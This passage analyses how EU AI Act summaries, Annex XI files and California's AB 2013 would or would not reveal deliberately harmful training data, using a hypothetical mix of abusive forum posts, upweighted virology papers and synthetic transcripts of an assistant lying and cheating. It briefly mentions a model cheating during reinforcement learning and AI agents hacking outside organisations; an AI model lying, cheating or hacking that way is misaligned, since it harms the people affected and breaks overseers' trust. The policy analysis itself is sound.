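The test mixture contains 8 trillion tokens from public datasets, so the 3% threshold is 240 billion tokens. Batch A has 5 billion, or 0.06% of the public data, so the developer doesn't have to name it. The developer only has to describe its smaller public datasets in general terms, and "online discussions in English" would be accurate. If A made up 10% of all the training data, as the 4chan posts did in Li and colleagues' best-performing mixture, it would contain a trillion tokens, and the developer would have to name it and link to it.

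The threshold rises with the amount of public data, so developers must disclose more about small models than large ones. In a model trained on 100 billion public tokens, batch A would be 5% of the public data, and the developer would have to name it. The developer of the test mixture could add more than 40 archives the size of batch A without naming any of them. The Commission forbids developers to split one dataset to stay under the threshold, but using separate archives from different forums would not break that rule.

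In the public summary, the developer would report Batch B with a "yes" and a tick next to "text". The European Commission explains that licensed data needs little disclosure because the rightsholders are parties to the agreements. That makes sense for copyright, since a journal publisher knows what it licensed, but it doesn't help people worried about hazardous knowledge. The template gives "scientific text" as an example of a type of content, and the developer could use that phrase for both Batch B and millions of harmless papers.

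The extra weight on B would not appear, because the template has no field for repeats and the developer reports the size of its data as it stands before training. The Commission says that it does not require "the exact mix and composition of data sources".

The developer would have to disclose more if it had obtained the same papers from a data broker without a licence from the rightsholders. It would then need to describe the nature of the collection, or name the collection if it was publicly known. There is no security reason for the difference.

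For batch C, the developer answers "yes" and "text", names the model that wrote the transcripts, and links to that model's summary. If the model is not on the market, the developer has to provide some information about it, partly so that nobody can hide a source by passing it through an unreleased model. The reader would learn which AI wrote the transcripts, but not that they show an assistant lying and cheating.

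If the developer had paid people to write the same transcripts, the transcripts would count as another source of data and need a narrative description. A model's cheating during its own reinforcement learning may not count as synthetic data, because that field covers training on the output of "another AI model".

### If the developer scrapes the forum itself

The developer has to disclose much more about Batch A if it downloads the posts from the forum itself instead of using an archive that someone else compiled. It then has to describe the kinds of site it scraped, and forums are one of the template's examples. It also has to list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content scraped.

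The forum would almost certainly be on that list. Even if all 2 trillion tokens outside the public datasets came from scraping, at most 400 domains could supply 5 billion tokens each. So the forum would be in the top 10% if the crawl covered at least 4,000 domains, and a crawl of 2 trillion tokens would normally cover far more. A small company can list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, but the forum would probably be on that list too.

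The developer therefore has to name the source of the posts if it scrapes them but not if it gets them from an archive, although the model learns the same thing either way. Even when the source is named, a reader would have to recognise it among hundreds or thousands of names and guess why it was there. An abusive section of a large discussion site would appear only under the name of the whole site, and posts from hundreds of small forums might not appear at all.

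The rule is also unclear for models trained on more than text. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that developers could not tell whether to count the top 10% separately for each modality or across all of them, or how to measure size. Batch A would take up about 20 gigabytes, less than a day of high-definition video. If a developer ranked all its sources by file size, video sites could rank above the forum.

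### What OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market. The summary reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, without stating which of its many releases OpenAI used.

OpenAI added a third box, "Other", to the yes-or-no question about licensed data. It ticked that box and explained that it has "broad partnerships" that may include access to non-public content. If a developer did the same for the test mixture, its summary would not even include a "yes" for batch B.

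In the field for scraped domains, OpenAI gives kinds of source instead of names. These include academic and patent repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". A large abusive forum could fit the last category. Domain names here would have exposed a developer that scraped batch A itself.

OpenAI disclosed more about synthetic data. It named three of its own models, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and added that specialised models, some from other companies, may generate examples for purposes such as coding, reasoning and safety. The template doesn't require developers to state these purposes. Even if a developer listed batch C under "safety", a reader would not know whether the examples showed an assistant refusing a request, admitting a mistake or lying.

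OpenAI mentions safety filtering for text, images, audio and video in its summary, but does not define "safety" or say how much it removed. The filter might target abuse, weapons information, malware or all three. These omissions don't break the rules, because the template doesn't cover such filters. OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash matching, the method LAION used to clean its dataset by comparing it with known images. Readers can't tell from this whether OpenAI used hash matching on the data for this model.

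OpenAI also states that its disclosures apply to all later releases of the model. The Commission allows developers to reuse a summary only if its contents would be the same. But a summary this general would rarely need to change. OpenAI could add a batch like C to a later release's training data without changing the summary, because it already mentions synthetic text for safety.

### How the summaries score

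The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method. An evaluator answers up to 242 questions about a summary, such as whether the developer named its crawlers, and a second person checks the answers. Each answer scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and important questions count for more. The transparency grade covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness grade covers whether people can find and understand the summary.

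The grades below come from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
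| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* sets the threshold for a C+ at 60% and defines the grade as meaning that the documentation is "somewhat transparent and useful with major limitations". The threshold for a D+ is 40%. The Lab has given a D+ for usefulness to every summary it has graded from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The top grades went to small developers such as Pleias, which suggests that the larger companies could fill in the template properly if they chose to.

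The Lab has found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. By its preliminary count, another 46 models should have a summary but don't seem to. These include Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and gpt-oss, although OpenAI described gpt-oss's biology filter in other documents. The Lab may have missed some summaries, because developers often publish them in places that are hard to find.

Coverage has improved quickly, though. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office could start enforcing the rules.

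On 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled. The Lab also found that the section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child abuse images or any other relevant measure.

A good grade would not show that a model's data was free of deliberately harmful material. Bria 3.2, an image model whose developer reports using only licensed data, has a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues note that licensed data requires relatively little disclosure. A developer that trained a model entirely on batch B could probably get equally good grades. The Lab also assumes that a developer's answers are correct unless the summary itself gives a reason to doubt them.

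Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that rules like the EU's cannot create accountability while the reasons behind datasets stay hidden. The test mixture supports this argument, because its developer could complete every field honestly and earn an A+ without saying why it chose any of the three batches.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

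The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission also contacted developers that had not published their training-data summaries. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

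Developers of the most advanced models received further requests for information about security. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that in October, after AI agents had hacked outside organisations, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said these requests covered issues "such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Her examples did not include the choice of training data.

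Stricter enforcement would help with batch A if the developer had scraped it, because the AI Office could insist on the missing list of domains. It would do little about the archive version of A, or about B and C, because the developer could leave out the important facts and still comply with the template. When it supervises the summaries, the AI Office will also not check whether specific content went into a model.

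Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers. An employee who knew about all three batches could report them, but the AI Office could do nothing about the summary unless the developer had broken a rule.

### What the confidential file must contain

Article 53(1)(a) also requires developers to keep technical documentation about each model, and an annex to the Act sets out the minimum contents. The law firm Taylor Wessing's guide, *Obligations on GPAI providers*, explains that developers must keep the documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.

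The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) requires developers to record "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies", such as cleaning and filtering. They must also record how much data they used, its main characteristics, how they found and chose it, and their measures for detecting unsuitable sources. This goes well beyond the public summary, so an official could learn, for instance, about a filter for abusive but lawful content, which the public template leaves out.

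Another point in the same annex, which Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces, covers the model and the training process. It requires the developer to state "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and what the model is designed to optimise for. An outsider needs the rationale to tell whether the developer included harmful data deliberately or by accident.

However, the word "rationale" is in the point about design and training, while the point about data covers how the developer selected it. For the test mixture, the developer would have only a weak argument that it therefore has to explain how it chose the data but not why. It chose each batch for its expected effect on the model, which makes the choice part of the training design, and it could hardly explain how it selected an archive of abuse without giving the reason.

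Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that nobody compels developers to disclose safety choices, such as what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing, as decisions. Annex XI gives the AI Office a better basis for asking about training data than her argument suggests, but developers still decide which of their choices are "key". Developers also have a reason to write as little as possible, since a written rationale could become evidence in a product-liability case.

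The annex also allows some discretion about detail. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* opens by requiring information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A developer could use this condition to justify a short description of the data for a low-risk model, but would find it harder to justify one for a model with advanced biology skills.

### Whether A, B and C would appear in it

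Batch A is the easiest to leave out. The annex doesn't require a list of every source, and a developer describing 10 trillion tokens could cover the archive with a phrase such as "public discussion forums". If it added the posts to make toxicity easier to suppress, an honest developer should explain that in the file. But it might decide that 0.05% of the data was too small to count as a key design choice, even though it had chosen that share carefully.

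Batch B is harder to omit because the licence is part of the papers' provenance, and virology and toxicology are among the collection's main characteristics. The extra weight is less certain to appear, because a developer could count the collection once, however many times the model trained on it. The developer should then record the repeats under training techniques, where an official who read only the data entry would miss them.

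Batch C is the most likely to appear in the file, since the developer can't explain how it obtained the transcripts without describing how an AI generated them. The marker that labels them as bad is part of the training method, and a developer that sees the batch as safety work has good reason to mention it. The file could still be too vague if it only said "synthetic dialogues for safety training", which would be true, but an official would have to ask what the assistant did in them and whether the model learned to copy it.

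### Who can read the file, and when

Developers have to send the file only when an authority asks for it. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets out how this should work. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) describes its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the transparency chapter comes with a Model Documentation Form, where developers can record the information the Act requires.

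Under that chapter, as published by the European Commission (2025), an authority requesting information from the form must state its legal basis and purpose, and may request only what is "strictly necessary" for its tasks at the time. Officials who receive the information must keep it secure and protect trade secrets. These protections would suit the list of papers in batch B.

The limits on requests make it harder to find something that nobody suspects. An official has to explain why a question about the data is necessary before knowing whether the data contains anything unusual, and the public summary would give no hint of A, B or C. A general question about how the developer selected its data would probably be easy to justify, because the annex already requires that information. But officials would probably need evidence of a problem before requesting the full instructions used to generate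 C.

Companies that build products on a model get less information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* covers what they receive, which includes the type and provenance of the data and the curation methods, but not the rationale for design choices. A company building a children's tutor on a model trained on the test mixture might therefore learn that the data included forum posts, but not that the developer had deliberately added abusive ones.

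Developers that sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of their most capable models before release, without waiting for a request. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each token, a model trained on the test mixture would pass that threshold at about 170 billion parameters.

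Batch B would probably be relevant to such a report, because the developer has to assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer might mention Batch C as a safeguard against deception, but could easily leave out Batch A, because abusive language is much further from the catastrophic risks that the chapter concentrates on. Developers can choose which chapters to sign. Blankvoort and colleagues note that xAI signed the safety chapter but not the transparency one, although it still has to comply with the Act's documentation rules.

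The largest gap concerns models that anyone can download. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence must publish the summary, but the Act exempts them from keeping the confidential file unless the model has systemic risk. A smaller open model trained on A and B might therefore have no official record of why the developer used them, even though anyone could remove the model's safeguards.

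## California's training-data law and the constitutional challenge to it

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a summary of their training data on their own websites, but it doesn't require them to keep a fuller confidential file, as the EU does. The developer of the test mixture would not have to say that any of its data was harmful, though it might have to give some reason for using that data. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has asked the courts to block the law, and the result will affect any future duty to disclose harmful data.

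### The twelve items

The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, applies to generative AI released in 2022 or later that people in California can use, paid or free. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets covering at least twelve items. The legislature amended the section in 2025, but the current text on Counsel Stack lists the same twelve. The right-hand column below gives vague answers that the developer of the test mixture might try.

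| What the developer must state | A vague answer for the test mixture |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public archives, publishers and AI models |
| How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | They help it understand language and science |
| Number of data points, which may be a range | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data points | Text, some with quality labels |
| Whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, or is all in the public domain | Some is copyrighted |
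| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Some of them |
| Whether they include personal information | Yes |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Yes, on some web pages |
| Whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified them, and why | Yes, to improve quality |
| When the developer collected the data | 2018 to the present |
| When the developer first used the datasets | Early 2026 |
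| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes |

A reader would learn nothing about A, B or C from these answers. Whether the answers would satisfy the law depends partly on whether a developer may describe all its data together. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that legislators replaced a stricter duty to describe each dataset with a "high-level summary", but argues that a single collective summary may still conflict with the law's text and purpose. If developers had to give the source of each dataset, they would have to name the archive in batch A, because California has no minimum size like the EU's 3% threshold.

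An earlier draft would have required developers to disclose more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) analyses a June 2024 version that required developers to define each category of data and publish sample values. That version also required them to describe any cleaning of the data, while the final law only requires them to state whether they did any and why. A sample from batch C might have shown an assistant lying, although the developer could have chosen a harmless one.

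The committee's main concerns were bias, false outputs, privacy and copyright. It also quoted an article warning that secrecy makes it harder to remove harmful content from training data. The committee did not discuss developers who add such content on purpose.

### Answers that could reveal harmful data

For the test mixture, the law's most promising requirement is that developers describe how their datasets further the system's intended purpose. In the EU, developers record their rationale only in the confidential file, whereas California requires them to publish at least some of it. A full answer for batch A would be that the posts make abusive language easier to suppress. But the developer could instead write that its data helps the model understand language, which is true of every text it used.

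Developers must describe the types of data points in their datasets, which for labelled data means stating the types of labels. Batch C has a marker meaning "bad behaviour", so a developer who described it frankly would reveal that some of the data shows conduct the developer wants the model to avoid. The developer could also defend a much vaguer description, such as "quality labels".

For unlabelled data, the developer must give the general characteristics. If it described each dataset separately, it would find it hard not to mention abuse, the most obvious characteristic of an archive of abusive posts, or the virology in batch B. But it could describe all 10 trillion tokens together as "text" and mention neither.

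The requirement about cleaning doesn't cover harmful text that a developer deliberately includes unchanged. A developer that exempted batch A from its toxicity filter did not clean the posts, so it has nothing to explain. If it had rewritten them as moral lessons, as Maini and colleagues did with harmful web pages, it would have to explain why. A developer therefore has to explain more if it makes abusive text milder than if it uses the text raw. It is less clear whether the requirement covers the extra weight on batch B, because training on the papers several times changes their influence on the model but not their content.

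For batch C, the developer would have to disclose that it used synthetic data, but the statute makes explaining the data's purpose optional. The developer could argue that this also excuses it from explaining C under the general requirement about purpose, since the option would otherwise be pointless. It might even argue that C isn't synthetic data, because the law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. If a model wrote the transcripts from a short instruction, the developer could say it had no seed data.

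In other respects the law is broad. It counts testing, validation and fine-tuning as training, and the summary must cover datasets used in the system's "development". Those datasets might include examples a developer used only to build a separate lie detector.

Developers must also update the summary before they release a version that works materially differently, including because of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 coding examples changed GPT-4o's behaviour so much that a company offering the resulting model to Californians would probably have to update its summary first. In the EU, it could have up to six months to do so.

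### Exemptions and enforcement

AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is to fly aircraft in US airspace, and military or national-security systems available only to a federal body. It also exempts systems whose sole purpose is "security and integrity". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the term means the ability to detect security incidents, resist malicious or illegal actions, and keep people physically safe.

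The security exemption could allow some developers to keep hazardous training data undisclosed. RedSage, which researchers trained on billions of tokens of cybersecurity text, might qualify if someone offered it only for defence. Its developer would then not have to publish anything about hacking texts it had deliberately chosen. A general-purpose model trained on the same texts would not qualify.

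The law has no general exemption for small companies or developers of open-weight models (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may also count as a developer, according to the law firm Goodwin's alert *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026).

The statute sets no penalties. Popular AI reports that an Assembly committee expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, and that California's Department of Justice has requested money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. The state could take action against a developer for publishing nothing or too little. But Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law doesn't define "high-level", so it is unclear how much detail developers must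 publish.

### What the companies published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It lists public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, totaling "trillions of tokens". OpenAI says it uses data to help its systems "better understand human language and the world", and processes it to improve "performance and accuracy".

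In its California document, OpenAI does not mention safety as a reason for processing its data, although it does in its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra. The California document is therefore less informative, even though California requires developers to give a purpose and the EU does not. OpenAI could have trained its models on A, B and C without needing to change the California document.

Anthropic's disclosure is longer than OpenAI's and goes through the items one by one. Goodwin found that it gives more context, for example about web crawling and personal information, but that neither company identifies a specific dataset. Anthropic lists four types of data: text, images, human preference data, and "safety and adversarial data".

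The phrase "safety and adversarial data" is the closest Anthropic or OpenAI comes to disclosing something like batch C. It could refer to transcripts of lying, refusals, jailbreak attempts or questions about weapons. Human preference data could also contain harmful text in the rejected answers.

Anthropic's privacy policy is more specific than the phrase "safety and adversarial data" about where some harmful data comes from and what Anthropic wants it for. A clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* lets the company use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content, even when the user has opted out of training.

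xAI has published a disclosure too, despite its lawsuit. It names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI.

In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Tyler Johnston criticises all three companies' disclosures as vague, though he thinks Anthropic's may be the best. He believes Claude wrote it. An AI detector classified the whole text as AI-generated, and the file's title still contained the word "DRAFT". His complaints about the content matter more, because an AI could have written an accurate disclosure.

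Anthropic wrote in its disclosure that it trains its models on "billions of tokens", which Johnston thinks is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. Meta had already used 15 trillion tokens for a model in 2024. Anthropic also referred readers to its system cards for the dates of data collection, but Johnston could not find the dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. He adds that the disclosure doesn't mention the books Anthropic bought and scanned, and that it doesn't list audio as a data type although Claude has a voice mode.

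Johnston also criticises the law itself because it makes developers disclose when they first used a dataset, but not whether the dataset contains child abuse images or information about biological weapons, or exactly how they filtered such material. He would like to know whether Anthropic trained its models on virology or "biothreat research". A "yes" about virology would be true of most general-purpose models, so readers would also need to know how much virology data the developer used and whether it gave that data extra weight.

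Two state laws on the safety of advanced AI do not fill this gap, because neither requires a description of training data. California's SB 53 covers safety frameworks, risk disclosures and whistleblower protection (Ticong, *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, 2025). Anthropic's compliance plan deals with risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act concerns safety plans and incident reports. A developer might mention in its safety framework that it filtered out weapons information, but it could leave out batch A.

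### Why xAI sued

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports.

The company made three constitutional claims. It argued that California was violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak about how it builds its models, that the law was too vague to follow, and that publishing its trade secrets would amount to the state taking its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation.

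A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. xAI said its employees sign confidentiality agreements and that it restricts access to its datasets, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The company claimed that the sources, sizes and types of its data, and how the data serves its models, were all trade secrets.

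### Judge Bernal's ruling

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, as a preliminary injunction requires.

On the speech claim, much depends on how strictly a court examines the law. American courts give companies less protection when the speech is commercial, meaning roughly that it concerns a product or a sale. Three tests are in dispute:

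| Test | What California would have to show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a rule that fits it tightly | xAI |
| *Central Hudson* | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances without going further than necessary | Judge Bernal |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Several of the law's supporters |

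Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. According to the excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data. He was tempted to apply *Zauderer* but applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertising.

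Under that test, he thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, though not a likelihood. He did not believe the information would be useless to every consumer. But he allowed that xAI might later prove that high-level summaries are of little use, or that the law goes further than necessary.

Vague disclosures could help xAI prove this. If customers learn nothing from a statement that a model was trained on public data, California will struggle to show that the law directly advances their interests. But requiring enough detail to make the summaries useful would strengthen the claim that the state is forcing companies to reveal trade secrets.

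xAI had not yet made that claim specific enough. Bernal objected to its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). According to the case timeline in Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta*, he found that xAI hadn't shown that the law would affect any trade secrets.

Bernal also rejected the vagueness claim for now, because the law's list of items makes up for the unclear phrase "high-level summary". He did not decide whether "development" data includes more than "training" data. A final judgment could still go either way. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, an article by the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that Bernal denied emergency relief without endorsing the law's constitutionality.

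### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Bernal has paused his own case in the meantime, but developers still have to comply with the law.

In its appeal, xAI argues for strict scrutiny and says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, according to Popular AI. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product and that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state calls transparency "an important governmental interest".

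Several outside groups filed briefs supporting the state in July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit joined by 28 scholars and organisations, compares the summaries to ingredient labels. It points out that xAI compared training data to ingredients when arguing that its recipe was secret. The comparison is limited for harmful data because an ingredient list normally tells a shopper what is in a product but not why. The developer of the test mixture could list forum posts, papers and transcripts without revealing what it expected them to do.

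The same brief cites legislators' concern about child abuse images in scraped data. It argues that the summaries would help the public find out whether developers had used datasets known to contain such images. A summary that named LAION-5B would help with this, but one that named no datasets, like those from OpenAI and Anthropic, would not.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief calling for relaxed review of laws that give people accurate information about products. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that another group of AI researchers and organisations argued that model outputs alone cannot reliably reveal problems such as illegal material in the training data. Outputs alone cannot reliably reveal the problem with batch B either, because testing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology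 doesn't show how easily someone could restore knowledge that the developer had suppressed.

At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The statute makes that hard to answer, because its twelve items are only a minimum. xAI (2026) had already raised the same objection in a Supreme Court brief, arguing that the Ninth Circuit's approach to compelled speech has "no limiting principle". Popular AI reports that the appeals court had not published a decision as of 28 November. Its decision will concern only the temporary block, so Bernal may still have to decide whether the law is constitutional.

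### When a label becomes an opinion

A law requiring developers to disclose harmful data would be easier to challenge than AB 2013, mainly because of *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2024. That case concerned AB 587, a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain types of content, such as hate speech and harassment.

The court rejected that requirement. According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, the court accepted that a platform's existing rules might be commercial speech, but held that a company's opinions about those rules and its reasons for them are a different kind of speech. AB 587 would have required a company to fit its practices into the state's categories, and so to take a position on what counts as hate speech and what to do about it.

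A duty to state how much "toxic" data a model was trained on could cause the same problem. If batch A contains a crude post attacking immigration, the developer would have to decide whether the post was abuse or political opinion. Stranisci and colleagues found that filters and human annotators often disagree about what is toxic. By contrast, a developer can name the forum where the post appeared without judging the post.

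A law that singled out toxic data would also make the state's motives easier to question. xAI has argued that California wants to influence what its models say by exposing the data behind them. Bernal answered that nothing in the wording of AB 2013 suggests this, and that the phrase about biased data that xAI cited came from a labour federation that supported the bill. A company challenging the new law could use the law's own wording as evidence of such a motive.

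### Counting instead of judging

One reply is to require developers to disclose facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the data. For batch B, a developer could report that it used 2,000 laboratory protocols for a fixed list of viruses, without saying whether the protocols were dangerous. People would still argue about borderline cases, such as what counts as a protocol, but those arguments would be more technical than political.

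For batch A, the state could ask for a measured score. "A named classifier scored 4% of the documents above 0.8" is a factual statement even if the classifier is poor. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that information is factual under *Zauderer* if it is literally true and not misleading, and that xAI writes its own disclosures and can include any explanation it likes. The developer of the test mixture could likewise explain the classifier's known errors.

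But choosing a classifier involves judgement. If the state picked a tool that mistakes discussions of racism for racism and made companies publish its results as "toxicity", a company could reasonably call the figure misleading. A safer rule would require each developer to report the filter it already uses, its threshold and any sources it exempted. This would resemble the disclosure of existing policies that the court in *X Corp.* treated as possible commercial speech, since the developer would not have to adopt the state's idea of toxicity. The rule would reveal batch A if the developer had exempted the archive from its filter, but not if the developer had no filter.

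A category or score doesn't show whether the developer included the data deliberately. To show that, the developer has to give a reason, and having to give reasons was part of the problem in *X Corp.* xAI has already challenged the two parts of AB 2013 that concern purpose, which require developers to explain how the datasets serve the system and why they cleaned them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that there is no controversy about why developers clean data or what their systems are for.

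That is probably right for routine cleaning, but a developer's reasons for training on abusive text could be more contentious. The statement "We added these posts because exposure to hate speech makes models safer" makes a disputed scientific claim, and what counts as hate speech is also disputed. The developer could instead state only its aim, as in "We added this archive to lower the finished model's score on a named toxicity test." This is also more useful to a regulator, who can run the test.

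### Would the disclosure achieve anything?

Even if a court treated the disclosure as factual, California would have to show under *Central Hudson* that the information directly advances a substantial interest. The evidence for this differs between the three batches.

It is weakest for A. The amount of 4chan data in Li and colleagues' models poorly predicted how abusive they were after treatment, so a company could argue that publishing that figure alone would mislead customers. California could respond by also requiring toxicity scores for the base and finished models, but that would compel more speech.

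The state's case is stronger for hazardous data in open-weight models. Safety from biological attack is a much more serious interest than curiosity about a product, and O'Brien and colleagues' relearning tests are evidence that the choice of training data affects that safety. For C, the state would have to explain why customers need to know about the label and the stage of training as well as the lying. Betley's control experiment would help because it showed how much the framing of bad examples matters.

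### Trade secrets in a narrower law

xAI's trade-secret claim failed at the first stage because it was too general. A law aimed at deliberate harmful data could give a company the specific secret that xAI lacked. Suppose that a developer spent millions of dollars finding the share of abusive text that makes its model easiest to control. A rival could copy that number without doing any of the experiments. The developer would have a much better argument for keeping it secret than for hiding the fact that it uses public web pages.

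AB 2013 has no provision for protecting trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring notes. The law at issue in *Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit case on which Bernal relied, offers a possible model. It required drug manufacturers to report information to a government agency, which published it unless it was a confidential trade secret. xAI argues that reporting to an agency differs from publishing on a company's own website, while Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says the difference doesn't affect whether the speech is commercial.

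The difference could still matter for the property claim. Under a law like the one in *Stolfi*, the developer could tell the public that it had added an archive of forum posts to make abuse easier to suppress, and give only the agency the archive's exact share and the titles and repeat counts of the papers in batch B. If the agency kept those details confidential, competitors would not get them from the state, so the developer would find it harder to claim that the state had destroyed the information's value.

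## What datasheets, model cards and open datasets reveal

AI researchers wrote voluntary standards for describing training data several years before the EU and California passed laws on it. One of these standards includes a question about offensive content that neither law contains. A few developers go further and publish the data itself, but the largest commercial developers disclose much less.

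### Datasheets

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern et al., 2018) proposed the same for training data. A dataset's creators answer a list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what others should use it for. They answer by hand because the work is meant to make them think about the risks.

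"Datasheets for Datasets" includes a question about whether anything in the dataset "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety" to someone viewing it. Creators who answer yes should "describe why", which most naturally means explaining why the material might upset someone. No question covers whether the creators wanted the material in the dataset.

Another question, "For what purpose was the dataset created?", comes closer to intent, but it concerns the whole dataset and the people who first made it. Someone other than the developer compiled the archive in batch A, perhaps to study online hate. Its datasheet could truthfully give that purpose and acknowledge the abuse without revealing that a developer later trained a model on the posts to make abuse easier to suppress.

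A virology paper isn't offensive, so the creators of batch B could answer "no" to the question about content. They might mention the hazard under a later question about harms from future uses, though its examples are unfair treatment, financial harm and legal risk. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few security questions to the datasheet, and one about hazardous knowledge would fit among them.

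Datasheets would work best for batch C. The developer made the transcripts itself, so the dataset and the training have the same purpose. Datasheets also include a question about labels, and the answer should reveal the marker that means "bad behaviour".

Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread them among the other questions. A regulator designing a form might do the same with questions about harmful data.

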